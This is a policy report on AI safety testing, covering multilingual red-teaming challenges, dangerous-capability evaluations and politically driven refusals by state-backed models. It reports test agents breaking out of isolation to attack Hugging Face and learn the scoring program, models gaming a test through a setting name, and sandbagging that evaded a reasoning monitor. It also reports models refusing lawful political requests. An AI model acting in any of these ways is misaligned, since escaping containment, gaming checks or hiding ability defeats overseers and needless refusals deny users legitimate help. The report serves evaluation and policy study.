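IMDA held another challenge in 2026 to test whether apps built with language models leak secret data. More than 80 people from 14 countries took part, with Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joining the original nine. They attacked simulated apps in English and regional languages, and an attack counted as successful if it extracted a hidden code. Nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful, so this challenge avoided the main weakness of the first.

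IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the code from an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words. IMDA suggests that the app may not have recognised "special words" and "protected information" as equivalent in Khmer.

This is only one person's experience with one app, and someone who had already solved the problem in English would know what to ask for in Khmer. But a safeguard could plausibly fail this way, because a filter that blocks certain English expressions can easily miss their equivalents in a language its developers never tested. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's Darshini Ramiah warns that protections that look strong in English can fail when users change language or script, or use regional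 slang.

Participants also found that an app could protect its data when given a prompt, then reveal it when they repeated the prompt. A test that tries each prompt once, as the joint test mostly did, will miss some of these failures.

### Language and severe risks

The 2024 challenge covered bias in ordinary use, and the 2026 challenge covered leaks. The joint test included violent crime and jailbreaks, but none of the three exercises tested for dangerous capabilities.

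Weak safeguards in even one language could matter for severe risks, because an attacker can choose which language to use. Someone who speaks only English can translate a request into Khmer and translate the answer back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can become less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages.

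A model's poor ability in a language gives some protection, because nonsensical instructions are of little use. A model that is fluent in a language but rarely refuses harmful requests in it is more worrying. Projects such as SEA-LION could increase this risk if they improve a model's fluency without also checking its refusals.

AI Singapore could start checking with little effort, because the joint test's prompts are public and include a Malay set. It could run the Malay prompts on SEA-LION v4.8 and the corresponding NVIDIA models, have Malay speakers judge the answers, and tell customers whether the regional training had weakened refusals in Malay.

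## Testing for dangerous capabilities, compared with leading US labs

Running those Malay prompts on SEA-LION would show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, but not whether it is capable enough to be dangerous once someone has removed the refusals. Dangerous-capability tests try to measure that, and they take much more work. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from these tests with their major models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute in China, also publishes such tests, though on other developers' models.

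### How a test works

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its biological tests in enough detail to follow them from start to finish. They begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what currently stops them. For its "High" level, OpenAI imagines a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The tests are valid only if, as OpenAI assumes, the novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

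OpenAI then needs tasks that require the missing skill. It can't ask a model to help make a real weapon, so it uses substitutes. One set has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

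The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance despite its refusals. OpenAI sometimes uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, and otherwise counts each refusal as a correct answer. The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, with 38 correct answers and 16 questions that it refused or sidestepped. That is well short of the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, but the score rises to 90% if the 16 are counted as correct, or to 86% if they are left out, as SecureBio does in its own tests.

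Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. SecureBio's 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on the virology questions, and OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score of an expert in the top fifth. The other three tests have expert baselines too.

| Test | Questions | Warning level | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
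| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Beating experts on written tests doesn't prove that a model would help a beginner much. An uplift study tests this more directly by comparing a group that has only the internet with a group that also has the model. If 10% of the first group and 25% of the second complete a task, the uplift is 15 percentage points. OpenAI has run such studies in real laboratories for earlier models and acknowledges that another study might change its view of Astra.

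The last step is a judgment call. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, though no formula required that decision. OpenAI also thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to distinguish one model from another.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic calls its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons CB-1, and its threshold for help with new ones CB-2. The table compares Astra with Claude Opus 5.5, using the summary of the Opus 5.5 system card on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

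| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High, as a precaution | Treated as CB-1, as a precaution |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Critical level not reached | CB-2 not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Critical level reached | No threshold in the summary |
| AI research | High level not reached | Threshold not reached |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AI Security Institute, four private red teams | METR |
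| Main restrictions | Monitoring; advanced cyber and biology work for vetted users only | Filters that block weapons help in real time; limits on some biology research |

The cyber verdict on Astra is the most serious in the table. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no hints. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke through an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

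The outside evidence is more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these results to justify a lower rating. Its choice of the higher rating, which limited what it could sell, is a point in favour of its process.

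According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for Daybreak Blue users.

For new biological weapons, OpenAI has no experts who have done the task and could supply a baseline. It instead tests whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, which the model can't have memorised. In one test, the model predicts how well three newly found bat coronaviruses can enter cells through a receptor from each of 35 mammals. The helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.45, below the provisional threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and says setting one was difficult.

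Anthropic relied more on expert judgement for the same risk. Its red-teamers found that Opus 5.5 had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it had used only the abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that non-experts missed. Anthropic has a clearer measure for AI research, a test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%.

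Outsiders can dispute judgements like these because the labs publish their reasons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic reached the same verdict on an earlier model. It says that, to its authors' knowledge, the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold dates from May 2026, about three months before that model came out.

### Where the US labs' tests failed

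OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed results, but both lost control of some of their own tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cyber tests.

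OpenAI responded by encrypting saved copies of Astra, monitoring the model's work inside the company and requiring alignment tests before staff could use it widely. It also switched one cyber test to a version that runs entirely offline. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". It later tried to tempt Opus 5.5 into leaving its test environment, and the model attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, all of which Anthropic rated as low severity.

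Some of the tests had ordinary design faults. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. It could see a setting whose name included "single_true", and some versions of the model inferred from this that there was only one. In a cyber test, Astra failed to exploit the intended vulnerability and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI reports both faults, has retired the first test and warns that scores on the second may be too high.

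A model can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hid anything in its real tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time, couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice. A low score from a very capable model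 is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Most state-backed developers' models probably aren't capable enough for this to matter much yet, so their tests could be easier to interpret.

### What the state-backed developers publish

The next table covers documents from state-backed and state-linked developers, using the same steps. Some of these developers have since released newer models. A dash means the point is not settled.

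| Developer and documents | Severe risks named | Test of dangerous ability | Threshold or stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42: framework and Jais 3 report | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | None in the report's safety section | In the framework |
| Naver: two frameworks and 2024 model report | Loss of control, biochemical weapons (2024 framework only) | – | Deployment matrix (2024 framework only) |
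| LG: risk taxonomy and K-EXAONE 2.0 card | Loss of control over AI | None on the card | No framework |
| TII: Falcon reports | – | – | None known |
| Apertus team: 2025 report | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks | Manual tests by team members | None in the main report |
| EuroLLM team: 2026 report | – | None among the listed benchmarks | – |

G42 has the rules but has published no results. The Apertus team has published some results, though no rule. Its tests used the finished model, and LG's benchmark measures only whether a model answers or refuses, so neither gives much evidence of what knowledge the models contain.

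An expert baseline would be the hardest part for a small team to produce, and none of the documents in the table is known to include one for weapons or cyberattacks. The developers could reuse existing baselines instead of recruiting experts, because OpenAI's warning levels and the virologists' scores are public. They would still need access to the questions, some of which their owners keep private so that models can't train on them.

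Government institutes could also do the testing. OpenAI's card includes the UK institute's findings on Astra, which gives customers a second opinion. Singapore's 2024 challenge included SEA-LION but tested only for cultural bias, and the institutes' joint test in ten languages included no models from state-backed developers. A national institute would have a conflict of interest in testing models its own government had paid for, so the results might be more credible if countries tested each other's models.

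### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the main example of a state-backed organisation that works on severe risks instead of leaving them to private labs. It wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation. The laboratory's page on the framework lists four broad kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise when AI spreads faster than institutions adapt.

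The framework divides each threat into three parts: where people use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability makes the harm possible. Where people use the model matters a great deal for open-weight models, because people can run them outside any monitored service.

The laboratory uses the analysis to set two kinds of limit. A red line is an outcome it considers intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning based on a specific way that outcome could occur. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be used routinely with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

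In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* applied these limits to 18 models. Thirteen had open weights, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, and the other five came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a February 2026 report with the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas and tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.

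| Area | Verdict, July 2025 | Update, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 new attack scenarios; models still failed tasks that needed long planning |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models much more persuasive |
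| Deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | 1–5% of bad training data enough to cause dishonesty in other areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents can pick up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow | New test in which the agent faces being shut down |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | Not updated |

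The laboratory's tests cover a wider range than the formal thresholds in either US system card, which leave out persuasion and self-replication. The laboratory also tests ways to reduce the risks it finds. One training method reduced how far models shifted their opinions under persuasion by up to 62%, without reducing their general capabilities. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents' unsafe habits. A developer that relies on a safety prompt, as the Jais team did in some tests of Jais 2, should take this result seriously. However, the Jais prompt was for a chat model, while the laboratory was testing agents.

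The biggest weakness is in biology, where the laboratory's first verdict was the least certain. It couldn't rule out that most of the 18 models had crossed the yellow line, and wrote that further claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper tests. The later update didn't cover the subject again. The knowledge tests also measure refusals, which are weak evidence of ability.

The February report is harder to base decisions on because neither its overview table nor its abstract gives risk zones. The July table had a column for them. Someone who reads only the February table and abstract can learn that newer models are more persuasive, but not whether any of them crossed a risk threshold.

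The rules for the yellow and red zones are also limited because Shanghai AI Laboratory didn't make any of the models in the two reports and can't suspend their development. If it puts an Alibaba model in the yellow zone, Alibaba decides what happens next. The published results don't show whether the laboratory would apply the rules to a model of its own.

Such results also become outdated quickly. In February, Liu and colleagues found that models could solve simple and moderate hacking tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of compiled software. By September, Astra had broken into a browser after working on it for 29 hours.

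Others in China have continued this work. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI launched a second version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026, under a headline about risk scores rising severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) sets out an approach specifically for models that anyone can download, the kind of release TII specialises in. Its contributors come from Concordia AI and Z.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI and, like TII, had no framework. Whether the new framework meets all of those commitments depends on its thresholds and stopping rules.

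### Whether models behind the frontier need these tests

A developer such as TII or LG could object that this kind of testing is for companies with the world's best models. The objection is partly reasonable, because full tests are expensive. OpenAI's baselines for three of its biology tests drew on 36 virologists and two groups of scientists with doctorates, one of 19 and one of 12. One measured part of its automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. A university consortium that paid for testing on this scale might have no money left to train a model.

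Testing a weaker model may also make little difference, since it adds little risk if a stronger open model is already available. METR offers its sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers as an illustration, not a recommendation.

But, as with the Seoul definition of frontier AI, a model's rank is a poor measure of its absolute danger. A developer's new model can be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it is further behind the leaders than its predecessor was.

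Anthropic takes precautions against dangerous capabilities even in models that are not its most capable. It describes Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, as "not at the frontier", and the model is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. But Anthropic treats it as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It gave Haiku the same protections against this as Claude Sonnet 5, which scored about the same as Haiku or lower on four automated tests of the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, but Anthropic still tested it for severe risks.

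This comparison is uncomfortable for G42 because the largest Jais 3 model roughly matched Sonnet 5 on the science test GPQA-Diamond about five months after Sonnet 5 came out. Of the 18 models in the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 report, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on that test, at 77.8%, and the best open-weight models scored 69.7%. The laboratory had been unable to clear most of the 18 for biological and chemical risks. Sixteen months later, a state-linked developer had released a downloadable model that beat all of them on GPQA-Diamond.

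This is still only a general science test. Developers may run it differently, and Anthropic deliberately rates its own models cautiously. The result also makes Jais 3 look closer to the best systems than it is, because strong models now all score near the top. But Anthropic runs Sonnet 5 behind filters, while anyone can run Jais 3 without them. It would be worthwhile for G42 to publish any evidence it has that Jais 3 is safe to release in this form.

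The argument that a release adds little risk also depends on testing. G42 could compare its model with a stronger Chinese one, but that is reassuring only if someone has found the Chinese model to be safe, or if it is dangerous and the damage is already done. If each developer relies on another's release to justify its own, they can all publish weights without anyone testing for dangerous capabilities. An attacker can also choose among several similar models, and the one with the weakest refusals or the best Arabic may be more useful than the one with the highest score.

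Shanghai AI Laboratory's work could supply part of the missing comparison. Its July 2025 cyber results are for models that are now too weak to be a useful reference for Jais 3. The February update covers stronger models but not biology, one of the two areas in G42's framework. New biological tests on current open-weight models would help every developer that wants to show its model is less capable than one already known to be safe.

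Anthropic's approach to Haiku 5.5 is a reasonable compromise for developers. Because the model wasn't at the frontier, Anthropic used automated tests for chemical and biological weapons and skipped the more expensive ones with experts and human participants. A state-backed developer could run similar tests on a copy of its model with the refusals removed, compare the scores with published expert baselines, and call in specialists only if the scores came close to those baselines. It could start with Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, which the Shanghai laboratory also used.

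Not every release needs even the automated tests. For a small dialect model like Falcon-Emirati, TII could probably just show that it scores far below a model someone has already tested. G42 and LG should run the automated tests on large models such as Jais 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 before publishing the weights, because they can't undo the release.

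## Cultural compliance and catastrophic risk as two meanings of safety

*Jais 3* reports that Jais models with 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters both scored above 98% on a test of how models handle sensitive Arab subjects. The larger model has far more scientific knowledge, so the two can't be equally useful to someone making a weapon. A high score on this kind of safety test therefore provides almost no information about catastrophic risk.

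Developers use the word "safety" for at least three goals. One is preventing ordinary harm, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or helping a fraudster. Another is conforming to a country's laws, religion and politics. A third is preventing catastrophe, meaning mass casualties, comparable damage or loss of human control over AI.

Some definitions mix the first two goals. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a paper on how well models suit Arab culture, selects its test prompts using a definition of "cultural safety" that covers sensitive topics in "Arabic cultural, religious, or political contexts". Under this definition, a model's safety score can fall for mocking a king as well as for insulting a minority.

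### Counting the categories

Published lists of risks give a rough idea of how much attention each goal gets. The table sorts them by putting two questions to each category, in this order:

1. Does its wording concern mass casualties, comparable large-scale damage or loss of human control over AI? If so, it counts as catastrophe.
2. If not, does it concern only a state, its laws or politics, a religion, official history or national values, without mentioning injury to a person, group or business? If so, it counts as conformity.

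Everything else counts as ordinary harm, including mixed categories such as "violence, obscenity, or pornography".

Two of the lists are government rules. China's is in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services. The UAE's is in its Cabinet's *Regulation of Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025), which covers media content.

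The counts for Jais 2 and LG classify risks by group rather than individually. All the regional types in Jais 2 count as conformity because they developed from eight headings in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* that include governance, economic policy and controversial history. LG's Korean Sensitivity domain also counts as conformity. Its Future Risk domain counts as catastrophe, but the figure of 36 is probably too high because the domain also covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

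| List | Categories | Ordinary harm | Conformity | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard for generative AI | 31 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
| UAE media content standards | 20 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Jais 2 risk types | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| LG's K-AUT | 226 | 130 | 60 | 36 |
| Naver's 2026 framework | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G42's framework | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

G42 is involved in two of these lists. Its framework covers only catastrophic risks, while the list that its lab and partners used to train Jais 2 has no category for them, although "malicious uses" comes close. A reader of only one list would badly misjudge what G42 means by safety.

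The number of categories is a crude measure of a standard's priorities, partly because an author can split one subject into many. Only four of the 31 categories in China's standard (13%) concern conformity. But the standard's recommended filter has at least 200 keywords for each of those four, at least 100 for each type of discrimination and no minimum for privacy or commercial violations. Those four categories get 32% of the keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks. None of the 31 categories names mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. The closest is promoting terrorism or extremism.

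### How national rules enter a model

China's standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets requirements for every stage of building a public AI service. It mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It also supports the registration these services must complete before launch. By that month, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

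*Data selection*

A provider has to sample each source before collecting data from it, and reject the whole source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A news site could be rejected because one article in 15 broke the rules, which would also exclude the other 14 from the training data. The provider samples again after collection and filters what remains.

*Annotators*

People who label training data must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and at least one reviewer must approve every example used for safety training. These rules give the provider tight control over what the model learns to treat as unsafe, but they leave labelers little room to disagree with the official view.

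*Preference training*

Developers then reward answers that follow the written rules. Many developers outside China do this too. LG scores answers against criteria based partly on South Korean law, and the Apertus team used a charter based on Swiss constitutional values.

*System prompts and filters*

A developer can also add rules after training. The Jais 2 safety prompt, for example, tells the model to keep political answers short and general. China's standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic models that takes account of culture as well as harm. It covers topics including blasphemy laws, apostasy, homosexuality and Islamic statehood, but doesn't necessarily block every mention of them.

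Filters and prompts affect only users of the service that applies them, but restrictions a model learned in training remain in its weights when people in other countries download them.

To pass China's assessment, a model has to answer a sample of at least 1,000 questions with no more than 10% of the answers showing any of the 31 risks. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, which include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Limiting refusals is a good idea. But a limit of 100 bad answers in 1,000, which might be tolerable for rumours or insults, would be far too loose for instructions on making a weapon.

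It isn't clear how strictly China enforces all this. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

### Saudi and Emirati content rules

The UAE's media rules don't bind model developers as such, but they show what the government punishes. The maximum fine is 1 million dirhams (about $270,000) for disrespecting religion, 500,000 for disrespecting the system of government or the state's policies, and 150,000 for promoting murder or rape, although inciting hatred or terrorism can also bring a fine of 500,000.

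Clyde & Co's *A comprehensive regulatory framework for media content violations* (2025) explains that the UAE's media content rules cover individuals and platforms as well as media institutions. According to Aletihad, the UAE Media Council has confirmed that the rules apply to AI-made content and that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures requires official approval. A user who posts a chatbot's satire of a minister could therefore face a fine. This gives TII and G42 a reason to train their models to avoid such satire, even if no rule requires them to.

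Saudi Arabia relies more on guidance. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the country has no AI-specific law and that SDAIA's generative AI guideline isn't binding. SDAIA has also released a draft national framework that separates low-risk from high-risk systems, according to the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*. The law firm Gowling WLG traces the framework's principles to Islamic values, including justice, human dignity and doing no harm. Most of these principles would fit a secular framework just as well, so their religious basis doesn't imply political censorship.

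Humain advertised its ALLaM-based chat app as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage", according to The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025). The website What's On Saudi Arabia reports that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, but does not describe their instructions.

Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, speculated that the app might comply with Saudi censorship requests. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested the model through the app and rated it highly for safety, dialect and reasoning, but there is no known independent test of the model's political refusals.

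### How often models refuse political requests

Most of the evidence on political refusals comes from Chinese models. Their developers are mainly private companies that must follow state rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about state-backed developers such as Humain or TII.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five US models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

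Pan and Xu used two comparisons to test other explanations for the refusals. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and US models was much smaller, so general caution or weaker technology can't account for all of it. The models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and US models, so the language of the training data can't fully explain the gap. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

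Refusal rates also don't count false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models. Political conformity can therefore cause ordinary harm by producing false information, which China's own standard lists as a risk.

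A later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has a better control. Its team, which is not the one that tested models for Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote 72 requests about lawful, nonviolent politics. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four US models refused outright in English. The last two rows group the same requests by what the user wanted.

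| Request | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Help with organising people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Help with expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Only the names changed, so neither the topic nor a model's general caution can explain the 62-point gap between China and the foreign democracy. In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, then refused the same help for Chinese cities.

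The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, so their refusals weren't limited to dissent. Liu and colleagues link this to earlier research which found that Chinese censorship targets collective action more than criticism.

When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, naming China had a much smaller effect, partly because the models often deflected instead of openly refusing. They deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% of their English ones. A test that counts only outright refusals would make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

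The US models had a milder version of the same pattern, and another test found the pattern for other countries too. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight US models and two from DeepSeek for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked in English, from an Australian address, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, and 34% of those about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

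DeepSeek almost certainly can't account for this 20-point gap alone, because two models out of ten could produce it only by refusing every request about the restrictive countries and none about the others. Some models' replies cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as the Saudi crown prince, but those models then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The Oversight Board doesn't know whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the difference.

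Sber, which develops GigaChat and is majority-owned by the Russian state, is a more direct example of a state-backed developer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and found very high refusal rates in Russian for GigaChat and YandexGPT. It also found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of the refusals may only mean that a model didn't recognise the person.

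### Protection or censorship

Cultural work can prevent harm that developers who don't know the country are more likely to miss, such as the insult based on a Thai idiom in Singapore's 2024 challenge. LG's rule on North Korean defectors counts as conformity in the table of categories, but it also protects a vulnerable group from being told that they aren't citizens.

A US lab can evidently do well on questions about Arab culture and social issues. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, GPT-4o gave only 41 harmful answers to such questions, while Meta's Llama 3 gave 413. Nobody would have known the size of this gap without the regional questions, which native Arabic speakers wrote.

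Whether a rule amounts to censorship depends on whom it protects. If a request becomes "unsafe" only when it names the developer's own government, the rule mainly protects that government. A developer could answer that it has to obey the law, and that refusing may keep a user from being arrested. These arguments have some merit inside the country, but they don't justify refusing a user in Australia or calling legal compliance safety.

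The Oversight Board recommends telling users when a law or government request has affected an answer, and naming the country and restriction involved. A developer could then obey the law without misleading anyone about why the answer changed. Researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment on Humain Chat by asking for help with the same petition set in Riyadh, Washington and an invented city. If the app helped with only the last two, its refusal to help with the Riyadh petition would be hard to describe as protecting users from harm.

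### Whether cultural work displaces work on catastrophe

Critics also worry that cultural compliance takes effort away from severe risks. China is the obvious test case because its content rules are so demanding. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) appeared in METR's December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks. Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, had helped draft the content standard.

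This fits the displacement theory, but TII, Mistral AI and Inflection AI, which are not Chinese, also lacked frameworks. Other Chinese organisations have worked on both cultural compliance and catastrophic risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for severe risks, and Zhipu has since contributed to a framework for open-weight models. Strict content rules evidently don't prevent work on catastrophic risk, though they could still slow it down.

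Evidence from elsewhere doesn't support a simple trade-off either. The Apertus team trained its model on a national charter and also tested it by hand for weapons risks. The EuroLLM team's report lists no safety benchmarks of either kind, so cultural work can't explain the lack of catastrophic-risk tests. In the clearest case of one kind of safety replacing another, Naver dropped its rules on severe risks in 2026, but its new framework concentrates on ordinary harm from services rather than on national politics or religion.

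If cultural testing displaces testing for catastrophic risk, money is unlikely to be the reason. LG's cultural benchmark needs only a small model to grade the answers, so cancelling it would pay for very little of the automated red-teaming that OpenAI did for Astra. The two kinds of testing also need different staff, since a native speaker who can judge an answer about Korean history usually can't judge one about virology.

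Convenience is a more plausible cause. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project that built safety test data, chose its 35 risk factors partly for how easily data could be constructed for them. Questions about insults or misinformation are much easier to write and grade than tests of weapons knowledge, so this criterion will tend to favour them. It doesn't have to exclude severe risks. *KSAFE-MM* includes weaponization in the same taxonomy as Korean cultural risks, although listing a risk falls far short of testing whether a model could cause it.

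A good cultural score can also make further testing seem unnecessary. A ministry choosing a model could easily take Jais 3's scores of over 98% to mean that the model is safe in every sense. G42 could prevent this by publishing a separate entry for biological and cyber capability beside the regional scores, even if it said only "not tested" for now.

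## Safety conditions when governments choose and fund model builders

A ministry that pays for a model can set conditions before the developer trains it. South Korea's contest for national foundation models is the best-documented example, because the Ministry of Science and ICT publishes much of its scoring. The ministry has already removed a strong team for breaking a rule about where its model came from. Safety seems to have been worth only a few points out of 100.

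### From the call to the last three teams

The ministry opened the contest on 20 June 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches 'National AI Team' Recruitment*, the goal was a model that performed at least 95% as well as the latest global ones. The ministry offered each applicant a chance at a pool of more than 1,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and up to 2 billion won a year to help pay researchers from abroad. It also judged teams on their plans to contribute to the wider AI industry. On 4 August the ministry chose its first five teams, with a budget of 200 billion won, or about $150 million (Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*).

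In the first round, which ended in January 2026, benchmarks were worth 40 points, expert reviews 35 and user evaluations 25. LG led all three parts and scored 90.2 in total. Naver Cloud finished in the top four, but the ministry removed it for building on existing weights. According to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), the independence rule also requires developers to design the architecture and build the dataset themselves.

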